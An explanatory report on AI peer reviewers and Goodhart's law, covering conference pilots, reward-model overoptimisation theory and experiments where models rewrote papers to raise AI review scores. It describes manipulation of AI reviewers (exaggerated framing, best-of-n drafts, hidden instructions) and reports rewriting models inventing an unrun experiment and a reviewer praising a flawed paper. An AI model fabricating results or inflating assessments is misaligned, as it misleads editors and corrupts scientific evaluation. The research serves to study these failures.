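# Optimising scientific papers for AI reviewers: Goodhart's law and the presentation of research

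## AI reviewers, scientific merit and Goodhart's law

In peer review, journals and conferences ask independent experts to judge a manuscript before they publish it. An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a paper and produces a written review, a score or both. Authors can raise the score by rewriting a paper without changing the research. When they do this deliberately, editors can learn less from the score about which papers are good. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim at it.

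Much of the interest in AI reviewers comes from the volume of submissions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 conference, up from about 15,000 the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people to handle them, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). Graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of this reviewing, almost always unpaid. In *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) thinks the temptation to automate it is real.

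### What an AI reviewer takes in and gives back

An AI reviewer receives the manuscript, usually as a PDF, with instructions and a rubric listing the venue's criteria. Its output generally follows the form that human reviewers fill in. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the form used at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The form has sections for a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, and numerical scores for soundness, presentation, contribution, the overall rating and the reviewer's confidence. Soundness is whether the methods and evidence support the claims, presentation is how clearly the paper sets them out, and contribution is how much the work adds. A rewrite that leaves the research unchanged therefore seems able to justify a better score for presentation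 but not for soundness.

Some systems do much more than answer a single prompt. The one Biswas and colleagues built for AAAI's 2026 conference (AAAI-26) converted each PDF to text and gave both versions to a language model. The model then examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could check the mathematics by running Python code, and it could search the web for related work. After that it drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and wrote a final version.

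The consequences of a wrong review depend on who uses it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 publications and institutional records and sorts AI review by the authority it carries. Private feedback to authors does not directly influence a decision. Advice to a human reviewer may change an official report, though the reviewer remains responsible for it. An additional AI review enters the formal record. A score that sorts papers for further attention nearly decides the outcome.

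### Official pilots and unofficial use

In autumn 2024, ICLR tested AI-generated advice to reviewers for its 2025 conference. An AI agent read each paper and a human's review of it, then commented on remarks in the review that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper. Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 reviews to receive this advice. The agent commented on 18,946 of them, and most of the rest needed no comments. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The agent did not receive the reviewers' scores, and its comments were not used in acceptance decisions.

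At AAAI-26, all 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. These reviews contained no scores or recommendations, but the senior committee members who decided which papers advanced could read them. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap on spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues. Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper. This suggests that the AI reviews probably had a modest influence on decisions, although the respondents may not be typical.

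The clearest case of AI scores deciding which papers advance is Agents4Science, an experimental conference held in October 2025 at which AI systems were both the main authors and the first reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three language models rated 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6, using the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went on to a human expert, and the other 174 went no further. Scores differed widely between models, with GPT-5 averaging 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 4.23. One Gemini review described a paper as groundbreaking and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either left experiments unfinished or shown only the favourable results.

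Later pilots have mostly kept AI out of acceptance decisions. According to its call for papers, AAAI will continue its AI reviews in 2027, still without ratings, but human reviewers will see them only after submitting their own. Senior committee members will also get AI-written summaries of the reviewers' discussion. NeurIPS is running an experiment in 2026 that randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work alone, with open-ended help from a language model, or with more structured help. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) announces a pilot at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

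Reviewers are already using AI outside the pilots. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a classifier over the public reviews of ICLR 2026 and labelled 15,899 of them fully AI-generated. The classifier detected some AI involvement, even if only in editing, in more than half of all the reviews.

The 21% estimate is open to question because it comes from Pangram's own AI-detection software, which the company sells. Emi tested for false positives on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed, and the classifier labelled none of them fully AI-generated. This is decent evidence that it rarely mislabels reviews written entirely by people in this way. However, Emi does not report how many AI-written reviews the classifier missed, and the 2022 test cannot show how well it distinguishes reviews written by a model from reviews written by a person and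 heavily edited by a model. The distinction matters because ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, a rule that ICLR (2025) restated amid complaints about low-quality AI reviews. NeurIPS similarly warns that a Pangram score of 100% for a paper indicates substantive AI use in many parts of the text, but does not mean that a model wrote all of it.

Evidence from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) suggests that cautious detection can miss many violations. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, were by people the organisers caught using language models after they had agreed not to. The organisers avoided generic AI-text detectors and checked every case by hand. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey after the same conference, 22.5%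 of the responding reviewers under that ban said they had used a language model. The gap is wide, although the first figure counts reviews and the second counts people, some of whom may have used a model only to understand a paper. Dudík also found that randomly assigning reviewers to the ban or to a more permissive policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, but this is hard to interpret when so many people ignored the ban.

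These unofficial reviews include ratings, unlike AAAI's official ones, and when a reviewer takes a rating from a model, the conference records it as the reviewer's own. AI scores therefore probably already influence acceptance more through reviewers' private use than through any official pilot at a major conference.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts. A second AI model preferred the AI review in every pair, and three former journal editors, who judged ten randomly chosen pairs, preferred it 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, found the study interesting but thought it did not substantiate its headline claims. King and Worthington say one option is for journals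 to drop routine human review. The author would submit the paper, an AI review generated with the journal's official prompt, and a reply to that review. The editor could then add another AI review using private prompts. Authors could presumably run the official prompt as often as they liked before submitting.

### Merit, content and framing

A hypothetical paper, referred to here as the sensor paper, helps show what a score is supposed to measure. It compares five methods for filling gaps in sensor readings, using one dataset on air quality and one on household electricity use. Four of the methods already exist, and the fifth is the researchers' own adjustment to the best of the four. The adjustment lowers the average error from 10.0 to 9.7 on the air quality data and from 8.0 to 7.8 on the electricity data.

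The sensor paper's scientific content consists of the five methods, the two datasets, the experiments and the error figures. Its presentation is the way the text describes, orders and emphasises that content. Framing is the part of presentation that influences how readers interpret the work, including how new, broad or strong they think it is. Without changing any number in the results, the researchers could frame the paper as a comparison in which a small adjustment helps a little, or as a new approach to incomplete data that beats existing methods across domains.

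A presentation-only revision changes how a paper is written but not its content. An AI reviewer's presentation sensitivity is the resulting change in its score. If the plain version of a paper scores 5 and a grander version scores 6, the sensitivity for that revision is one point.

Merit is the scientific worth that reviewers try to estimate, and nobody observes it directly. The sensor paper's merit would depend partly on whether the gain holds up on a third dataset and whether anyone who works with sensors would notice a 3% improvement. Editors therefore use review scores as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for merit. Human scores are noisy too. Thakkar and colleagues recount that when NeurIPS sent papers to two independent committees in 2014, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the acceptance decisions.

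AI scores carry some information. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used Pangram's labels to identify 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review. Given a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time and the average AI score did so about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures probably overstate how informative the scores are, because the people deciding on acceptance saw those scores, and acceptance is itself only a rough guide to merit. Still, AI scores and acceptance are statistically related, and Goodhart's law concerns relationships of this kind.

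### Goodhart's law as a failure of deployment

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. For example, a central bank might notice that spending moves with a measure of the money supply and start to steer that measure. Banks and borrowers then change their behaviour, and the relationship stops holding. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities, gave the version that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

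Strathern's wording is more absolute than Goodhart's. Goodhart's "tend to" probably suits peer review better, since a score that authors aim at can lose some of its value without becoming worthless. Strathern's setting is closer to peer review, though, because the people being assessed are the ones aiming at the measure, as authors do here. Later writers have distinguished several ways the law can operate, but all of them require a gap between the proxy and what it stands for, and presentation sensitivity is one such gap.

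Developers can easily miss this gap before an AI reviewer goes into service. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) says that the developers tested the system on public papers and reviews from recent conferences, and on papers written specially to check, among other things, whether it could find mathematical or logical errors. They also repeated runs to check consistency and tried adversarial inputs. Bianchi and colleagues tuned their AI reviewers' instructions on papers from ICLR 2022 and 2025 until the AI scores tracked the human ones more closely. King and Worthington used papers that scholars had sent to a human review service. These tests are sensible, but nearly everyone who wrote the papers expected human readers. The adversarial inputs are a partial exception, though an ordinary rewrite need not contain anything that such a test would catch.

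Suppose that, among papers written for people, those that claim a method works "across domains" usually do have broad evidence, because authors expect a human expert to object if they don't. An AI reviewer that gives extra credit for the phrase would then look accurate in testing. Once authors learn that the phrase earns credit, it also appears in papers like the sensor paper, which has only two datasets. The model still computes its scores the same way, but part of its accuracy depended on the link between the wording and the evidence, and that link has weakened. Deploying the reviewer has therefore caused what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, in which a model is applied to data unlike the data used to build or test it.

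Authors have always written for reviewers, but they could not consult the particular reviewer beforehand, and different experts want different things. An AI reviewer costs very little to run, and Emi expects most authors to ask a language model for a review before they submit. Baumann and colleagues found that the scores of two AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores, so a revision that raises the score from one model may well raise it from another. They report an average gain of 0.45 points from a single automated rewrite.

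Wang and colleagues broadly agree that tests on a fixed set of papers can overstate an AI reviewer's reliability once authors can observe, query and adapt to it. They caution that researchers have shifted AI scores in controlled experiments without changing the scientific content, but these experiments do not show that any venue accepted different papers as a result.

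## How a useful score fails once authors aim at it

Goodhart's law covers several failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a widely used classification with four variants, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a metric, and who accepts everything that scores above some threshold. In peer review, the editor is the regulator, merit is the goal and the review score is the metric.

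### Lucky scores and unfamiliar papers

Regressional Goodhart can occur without any misbehaviour. If a score equals merit plus noise, an editor who selects for high scores also selects for favourable noise. If the noise varies as much as merit does, a paper that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when merit and noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of score raises expected merit by a fraction of a point equal to merit's share of the score's variance.

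Under this rule, papers with higher scores are still better on average, and an editor who knows the fraction can discount the scores accordingly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, suggests that this makes the regressional variant the easiest to beat. The discount doesn't show which high-scoring papers were lucky, though, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact metric has this problem.

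Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the relationship between the metric and the goal was observed. The metric may rest on a simplified pattern that fits ordinary cases well but fails beyond them. Or the underlying relationship may change, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can measure and the readings come out too low. In peer review, suppose papers with more robustness checks usually have better evidence, and the papers used to build an AI reviewer contain at most ten checks each. A research agent, an AI system that carries out research and writes the paper, could add three hundred trivial ones. Nothing in the earlier papers shows how to judge such a paper, and the reviewer may just treat the extra checks as a sign of better evidence. Such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

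### Framing as a sign of care

Causal Goodhart is the variant that matters most for presentation. Two things can be correlated because one causes the other or because they share a cause, and changing one changes the other only in the first case. Researchers who check their analysis twice probably also take trouble over the introduction, and they know the literature well enough to say accurately what is new. Their care improves both the paper's merit and its framing. Good framing therefore predicts merit among papers written in the ordinary way, even for a reader who understands none of the methods.

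The connection no longer holds when authors change only the framing, for example by adding "across domains" to the sensor paper. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for chatbot answers. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained on people's preferences may learn to reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between intervening on a cause shared by the goal and the metric, on an intermediate step between them, and on the metric itself. A journal that trained its authors to be more careful would intervene on the shared cause, and would probably improve both merit and framing. Authors who rewrite only the framing are changing something that affects the score but not merit.

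This is close to the formal set-up in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines one function for the consensus judgement of responsible human experts and another for the AI reviewer's score. The submitting author looks for a fluent rewrite that raises the AI score a lot but leaves the expert judgement almost unchanged. Li and colleagues call this difference a "sensitivity mismatch". They changed only the abstract in their experiments.

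They go too far in inferring that the AI reviewer relies on stylistic features with no correlation to merit. A rewrite that raises the score while merit stays fixed shows that the wording doesn't cause merit, but the two could still correlate strongly in papers that nobody has optimised. They also partly assume that expert judgement stays constant. One of their three rewriting strategies exaggerates the paper's contribution, and an expert who noticed might well think less of the paper.

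The best real-world evidence of a writing signal losing its value comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 and used the wording of the abstracts to identify those probably written with a language model. For preprints posted since 2023, they compared the complexity of the writing, based on sentence length and syllables per word, with whether the paper had reached a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Promotional language, which is closer to framing, showed the same reversal, and so did the review scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

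If everyone could produce polished prose effortlessly, causal Goodhart alone should make the correlation fade towards zero. Its reversal suggests that something else is happening too. Perhaps authors with weaker results rely more on language models, or reviewers recognise the style and mark it down. Kusumegi and colleagues say their study does not identify causes and probably missed authors who heavily edited the model's text. The study is decent evidence that a once-useful signal has become unreliable, but weaker evidence about why.

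### Authors with goals of their own

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Sometimes the agent merely anticipates how the regulator will select. In other cases, which Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

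In the normal cobra effect, the agent finds and changes something that affects the metric but that the regulator had ignored. Authors who revise only their framing fit this description well. The mechanism is causal, because the rewrite breaks the link between framing and care, and the situation is adversarial, because the authors want a publication and the editor wants good research. Authors can do this without bad faith, since most presumably think their paper deserves a higher score.

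Authors can also create a Goodhart effect by selection alone. If they score many drafts with an AI reviewer and submit the highest-scoring one, some of the apparent gain is noise that a fresh review would not reproduce, which worsens the regressional problem. Hiding instructions in a manuscript is also adversarial, but much cruder.

### A numerical model

A small model shows how much damage different kinds of optimisation could do. Let M be a paper's merit, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let F be the strength of its framing. The AI reviewer's score is

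S = 0.5M + 0.5F + e,

where e is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. These weights are illustrative, not measured.

With natural framing, F = 0.6M + 0.8z, where z is an independent standard normal variable representing everything else that affects framing, such as a talent for writing. F then has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with merit. Substituting F into the score gives S = 0.8M + 0.4z + e. The score has variance 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 1.05, so its correlation with merit is 0.8/√1.05, or about 0.78.

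If every author reaches the same F, only 0.5M + e still varies, and the correlation drops to 0.71. If F varies independently of merit with a standard deviation of 1.5, perhaps because some authors optimise hard and others don't, the correlation drops to 0.49. The table also gives the share of random pairs in which the better paper gets the higher score, and the average merit of the top-scoring fifth. That average would be 1.40 if scores ranked papers perfectly by merit, and 0 if scores were random.

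| Framing | Correlation of score with merit | Pairs ranked correctly | Average merit of the top-scoring fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.78 | 79% | 1.09 |
| Natural, plus the same boost for everyone | 0.78 | 79% | 1.09 |
| Identical for everyone | 0.71 | 75% | 0.99 |
| Independent of merit, standard deviation 1 | 0.58 | 70% | 0.81 |
| Independent of merit, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.49 | 66% | 0.68 |

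Raising the threshold mostly corrects for uniform inflation. If every author raises F by one unit, every score rises by half a point. An editor who keeps a threshold that used to admit 20% of papers now admits 36%, but one who raises it by half a point accepts the same papers as before. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to any proxy makes its values wrong but leaves its ranking unchanged.

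Framing every paper identically makes the score less accurate if natural framing and merit have a correlation of 0.6, as assumed here, because natural framing then carries information about merit. If the correlation were below about 0.37, identical framing would make the score more accurate, since it would remove more distraction than information. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI reviewers, so it is unclear whether polishing every paper would be harmful or mildly helpful.

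The ranking becomes less accurate when only some authors optimise. Suppose half the authors, regardless of merit, raise their framing, F, by two units and the rest leave theirs unchanged. If the editor accepts the top fifth of all papers, about 32% of the optimised papers and about 8% of the others get in, even though the two groups are equally good. The ranking would be even less accurate if the weakest papers received the most polish, as the reversal in the preprint data might suggest. If the correlation between framing and merit changes from 0.6 to −0.6, the score's correlation with merit is only 0.30.

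Averaging more reviews from the same model would reduce the noise, e, but wouldn't solve this. Removing the noise entirely would raise the correlation from 0.78 to 0.89 under natural framing, but only from 0.49 to 0.55 with independent framing and a standard deviation of 1.5, because the same framing would affect every review. Giving framing less weight would help more, but would make the score somewhat less accurate while framing is still natural.

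The starting value of 0.78 is probably too high. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) examined 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the main reviewing platform for computational linguistics conferences. Overall scores from different human reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.264. If the reviewers' errors were independent, one reviewer's score would correlate at about 0.51 with whatever the reviewers jointly measure. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correlated with human scores at 0.246 on average across several prompts, even though each comparison used the human score closest to the model's.

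If the reviewer is noisier, with a standard deviation of about 1.33 for e, the correlation is 0.50 with natural framing, 0.35 with identical framing and 0.31 with independent framing. The order is the same, but most of the drop now comes from losing framing as a sign of merit, and it matters much less whether authors optimise equally.

### What happened with reward models

Researchers had measured a related failure before AI reviewers came into use. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy for human judgement. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on this "gold" model's preferences, optimised answers against a proxy, and then scored those answers with the gold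 model.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the language model so that its answers score higher. To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

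- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive constants fitted to the data. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still fitted up to n = 60,000. That was a good test of prediction, though the sixtyfold increase in n raised d by only about 30%. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and so withstood more optimisation.

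The downturn helps distinguish between types of Goodhart effect, because regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise slows the gains but never reverses them. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data, and thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies.

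Those experiments used GPT-3-era models, but later work broadly supports their findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the result is better evidence for a rise and fall than for the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever was smaller. More preference data therefore allows more optimisation, but with steeply diminishing returns.

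As optimisation continues, true quality can rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarises work in which it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Much depends on the tail of the proxy's error, meaning how often very large errors occur. An extremely high score is usually due to either the true value or the error, and usually to the error if the error has the heavier tail.

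In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a version of this for selecting items that score above a threshold. If the score's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold far enough leaves the selected items no better on average than unselected ones. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the selected items' expected true value keeps growing as the threshold rises. They tested two reward models, which looked consistent with light tails, but they thought errors in practice were unlikely to be independent of the true value.

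El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, mention research papers as one application and ask how well the measure tracks the goal among the top scorers. With normally distributed error, the correlation falls slowly as selection tightens. In their numerical model with natural framing, it is 0.78 across all papers, about 0.50 within the top fifth and about 0.36 within the top hundredth. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation at the top can become negative. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors, they warn that selecting less than about the top half may be counterproductive, even with an overall correlation of 0.9.

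In peer review, it is a poor assumption that a score's error is independent of a paper's merit, because natural framing depends on merit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting for higher scores keeps improving the goal, even as the correlation between score and goal fades among top scorers. They call this case benign. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and selecting harder drives the goal towards its minimum. In peer review, this would correspond to an AI reviewer that made its largest errors on the worst papers.

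It is hard to say which case applies to AI reviewers. A score with a maximum of 10 cannot have a heavy tail in the technical sense, and accepting the top fifth of papers is far from the extreme selection in the theorems. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) finds that, with bounded scores, picking the highest works well when few candidates come near the maximum but is riskier when many do. The second case seems more relevant to a lenient AI reviewer. The method of optimisation also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for a broad class of rewards, including some heavy-tailed ones, because its reward grows only with a power of log n. Authors who pick the best of a few drafts are doing something similar.

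### Fixed merit and a less informative score

The reward-model results apply only partly to revisions that change presentation alone. Optimising against a reward model changes the answer the user receives, so the answer itself can get worse. The sensor paper's adjustment still reduces the error by about 3% however grand the introduction becomes. There is no reason to expect a paper's merit to rise and fall as in Gao and colleagues' curves unless authors also change how much effort they put into the research. The AI score may level off after repeated revisions, but that would result from how the reviewer scores papers.

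The score becomes less informative about merit once authors aim at it. In the numerical model, it accounts for 61% of the variation in merit with natural framing, and 24% when framing varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.5. The submissions have the same average merit in both cases, but the average among accepted papers falls from 1.09 to 0.68 because some of the better papers lose their places to better-framed ones.

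An editor could easily miss this, because the two sets of scores would look almost identical. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0, and their standard deviations are 1.02 and 1.03. *Whether or Where?* (2026) runs into the same difficulty with best-of-n selection. Its check on whether the highest-scoring candidates are the best requires labelled outcomes as well as the scores. An editor would likewise need an independent judgement of merit for at least a sample of the papers to notice that the score had become less informative.

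## How much authors gain by revising for an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer's sensitivity to framing is harmful mainly because authors can discover it. AI reviewers often run on public models and follow published rubrics, so authors can get something close to the real review as often as they like before they submit. They mostly can't discover how framing affects human reviewers, because they submit once, wait for months and hear from a few strangers who may never see the paper again.

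Conferences sometimes supply the feedback themselves. Li and colleagues mention that ICML gave authors AI comments through an experimental Google tool before its 2026 deadline. Baumann and colleagues want organisers to publish the instructions and model versions behind any AI reviewer so that outsiders can audit it. This is sensible, but the same information would let authors simulate the review more accurately before submitting.

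The simplest way to use this access is to write several versions of a paper and keep the one that scores best. The author doesn't need to know what the reviewer rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that the average scores of differently worded versions of the sensor paper are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The better of two versions is then expected to score about 0.28 points above the mean, the best of five about 0.58 and the best of ten about 0.77. Repeating the process from the winning version can raise the score more, though further gains usually become harder to find.

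*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of this requires an intent to deceive. An author who asks a model for criticism, rewrites the passages it flagged and asks again is following ordinary advice about revision. But if the author keeps only the changes that raise the score, the paper will drift towards whatever the AI reviewer scores highly, whether or not that helps human readers.

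### Four experiments

Four studies from 2026 measured how much revising a paper for an AI reviewer can change its score. In all four, a language model rewrote the papers, and no human author checked the changes along the way.

| Study | Papers | AI reviewers | What could change | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | 60 random ICLR 2026 submissions | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The main text, in a single rewrite | No threshold; they measured the average change | +0.45 on a 10-point scale |
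| Hatzel and colleagues | 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review | Qwen3.6-35B | Wording and organisation, over ten rounds | Any rise in the overall score | 36% rose and 22% fell |
| Li and colleagues | 80 rejected conference papers, plus 20 from *Nature Communications* | GPT 5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash | The abstract only | A statistically significant rise across eight reviews | About 38% of the conference papers |
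| Yang and colleagues | More than 500 recent preprints | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini | Presentation throughout the paper | A rise of at least one point | 75.1%, with a mean gain of 1.21 on a 10-point scale |

The single rewrite is closest to what a busy author might do just before a deadline. Baumann and colleagues gave a model the paper's source file and an AI review of it, and asked for an improved version. They tried two rewriting models and four sets of instructions with each of the three reviewers, for a total of 24 combinations. Scores rose significantly in nearly all of them, and with every reviewer more scores rose than fell. However, some rewrites added invented material, including an experiment that nobody had run, so the gain of 0.45 doesn't measure presentation alone.

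Hatzel and colleagues repeated the cycle of review and revision ten times, using one model as both reviewer and editor. They gave the editing model three levels of freedom and, as a control, had the reviewer rescore the unedited papers. The 36% figure comes from the strictest setting, which allowed only cosmetic changes.

| What the editing model could do | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
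| Cosmetic changes only | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% |
| Improve the paper, with deeper changes neither encouraged nor forbidden | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% |
| Anything that might help, including inventing results | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% |
| No editing, new review only | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% |

Scores also rose for 27% of the unedited control papers, because the model doesn't always give the same paper the same score. The headline figure therefore greatly overstates the effect of editing. Compared with the control, cosmetic editing added about nine percentage points to the share of papers whose scores rose and took about six off the share whose scores fell. This was the only setting with a significant effect across all the papers at the study's strict threshold, and the effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

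Permission to invent results helped less than one might expect. Hatzel and colleagues found that the editing model seldom used it and mostly added methodological material instead. They suspect that the model's safeguards discouraged fabrication, or that the additions contradicted other parts of the paper and the reviewer marked them down.

Their procedure also used the same model to check each edit. The model could block an edit for being the wrong type or misquoting the paper, but any edit that passed was kept, even if it lowered the score. A real author would presumably go back to an earlier draft after a bad round, so this experiment probably understates what repeated revision can achieve.

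Li and colleagues did keep the best version at each step, but they changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of the conference papers' text. They tried three strategies: paraphrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the contribution. A paper counted towards the 38% if at least one of the three produced a significant rise. Among the successes, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini, which are large effects for a change to one paragraph.

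The results for *Nature Communications* were weaker, but this test used only one of the three strategies, so they aren't directly comparable with the 38%. Four of the 20 papers (20%) gained significantly with Gemini 3 Flash, by 0.66 points on average, which Li and colleagues describe as comparable to their conference results for the same reviewer. One paper (5%) gained significantly with GPT 5.4 Mini, as one would expect by chance from 20 tests at the 5% level.

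They suggest that reviews of the journal papers were harder to change because the papers were about twice as long, so the abstract made up only 1.5% of the text. That is plausible, but other things differed too. All 20 journal papers were about medicine and health, the journal had already accepted them, and the reviewer followed a different rubric.

Yang and colleagues allowed far more of the paper to change. Their system could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and could reword the descriptions of methods and results. Its rules prohibited changes to data, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results, but the rules alone don't show how well the content stayed fixed in practice. In each of up to eight rounds, the system read three AI reviews of the current version, edited the paper in response, obtained three new reviews and kept the new version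 only if the reviews were more favourable overall.

The average score from Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 3.80 to 5.27, and 87.0% of papers gained at least one point. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average rose from 4.18 to 5.42 and 79.8% of papers gained that much. With GPT-5-mini, it rose from 5.12 to 6.03 and 58.4% did. The headline figures of 1.21 points and 75.1% are averages over the three reviewers, whose results varied fairly widely.

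### What a gain of one point is worth

Revising the presentation raised a preprint's score by roughly the gap between an average accepted paper and an average rejected one. Yang and colleagues measured that gap by running the same three reviewers on 64 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025. Accepted papers scored 0.94 points higher than rejected ones with either Claude model and 1.17 points higher with GPT-5-mini.

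The revised preprints had low scores before revision, though. With the Claude reviewers, their final scores were about the same as those of the rejected ICLR papers, which averaged 5.14 and 5.37, and well below those of the accepted ones. With GPT-5-mini, their final scores were closer to those of the accepted papers. The comparison is rough, because the two sets contained different papers and the ICLR ones may have been in the models' training data. Still, it suggests that the typical revised preprint had improved a lot but was not a clear acceptance.

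### Why the success rates are not comparable

The studies define success too differently for their rates of 36%, 38% and 75% to show that revising the whole presentation works twice as well as revising the abstract. Suppose eight AI reviews of the sensor paper all give it a 5, and after a rewrite five of the eight give it a 6, raising the average by about 0.6 points. Li and colleagues would count this as a success, because such a consistent change would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.01). Yang and colleagues would not, because they require a rise of a full point. Hatzel and colleagues compare one review before the revision with one after it, so they would count the same rewrite as a success five times in eight.

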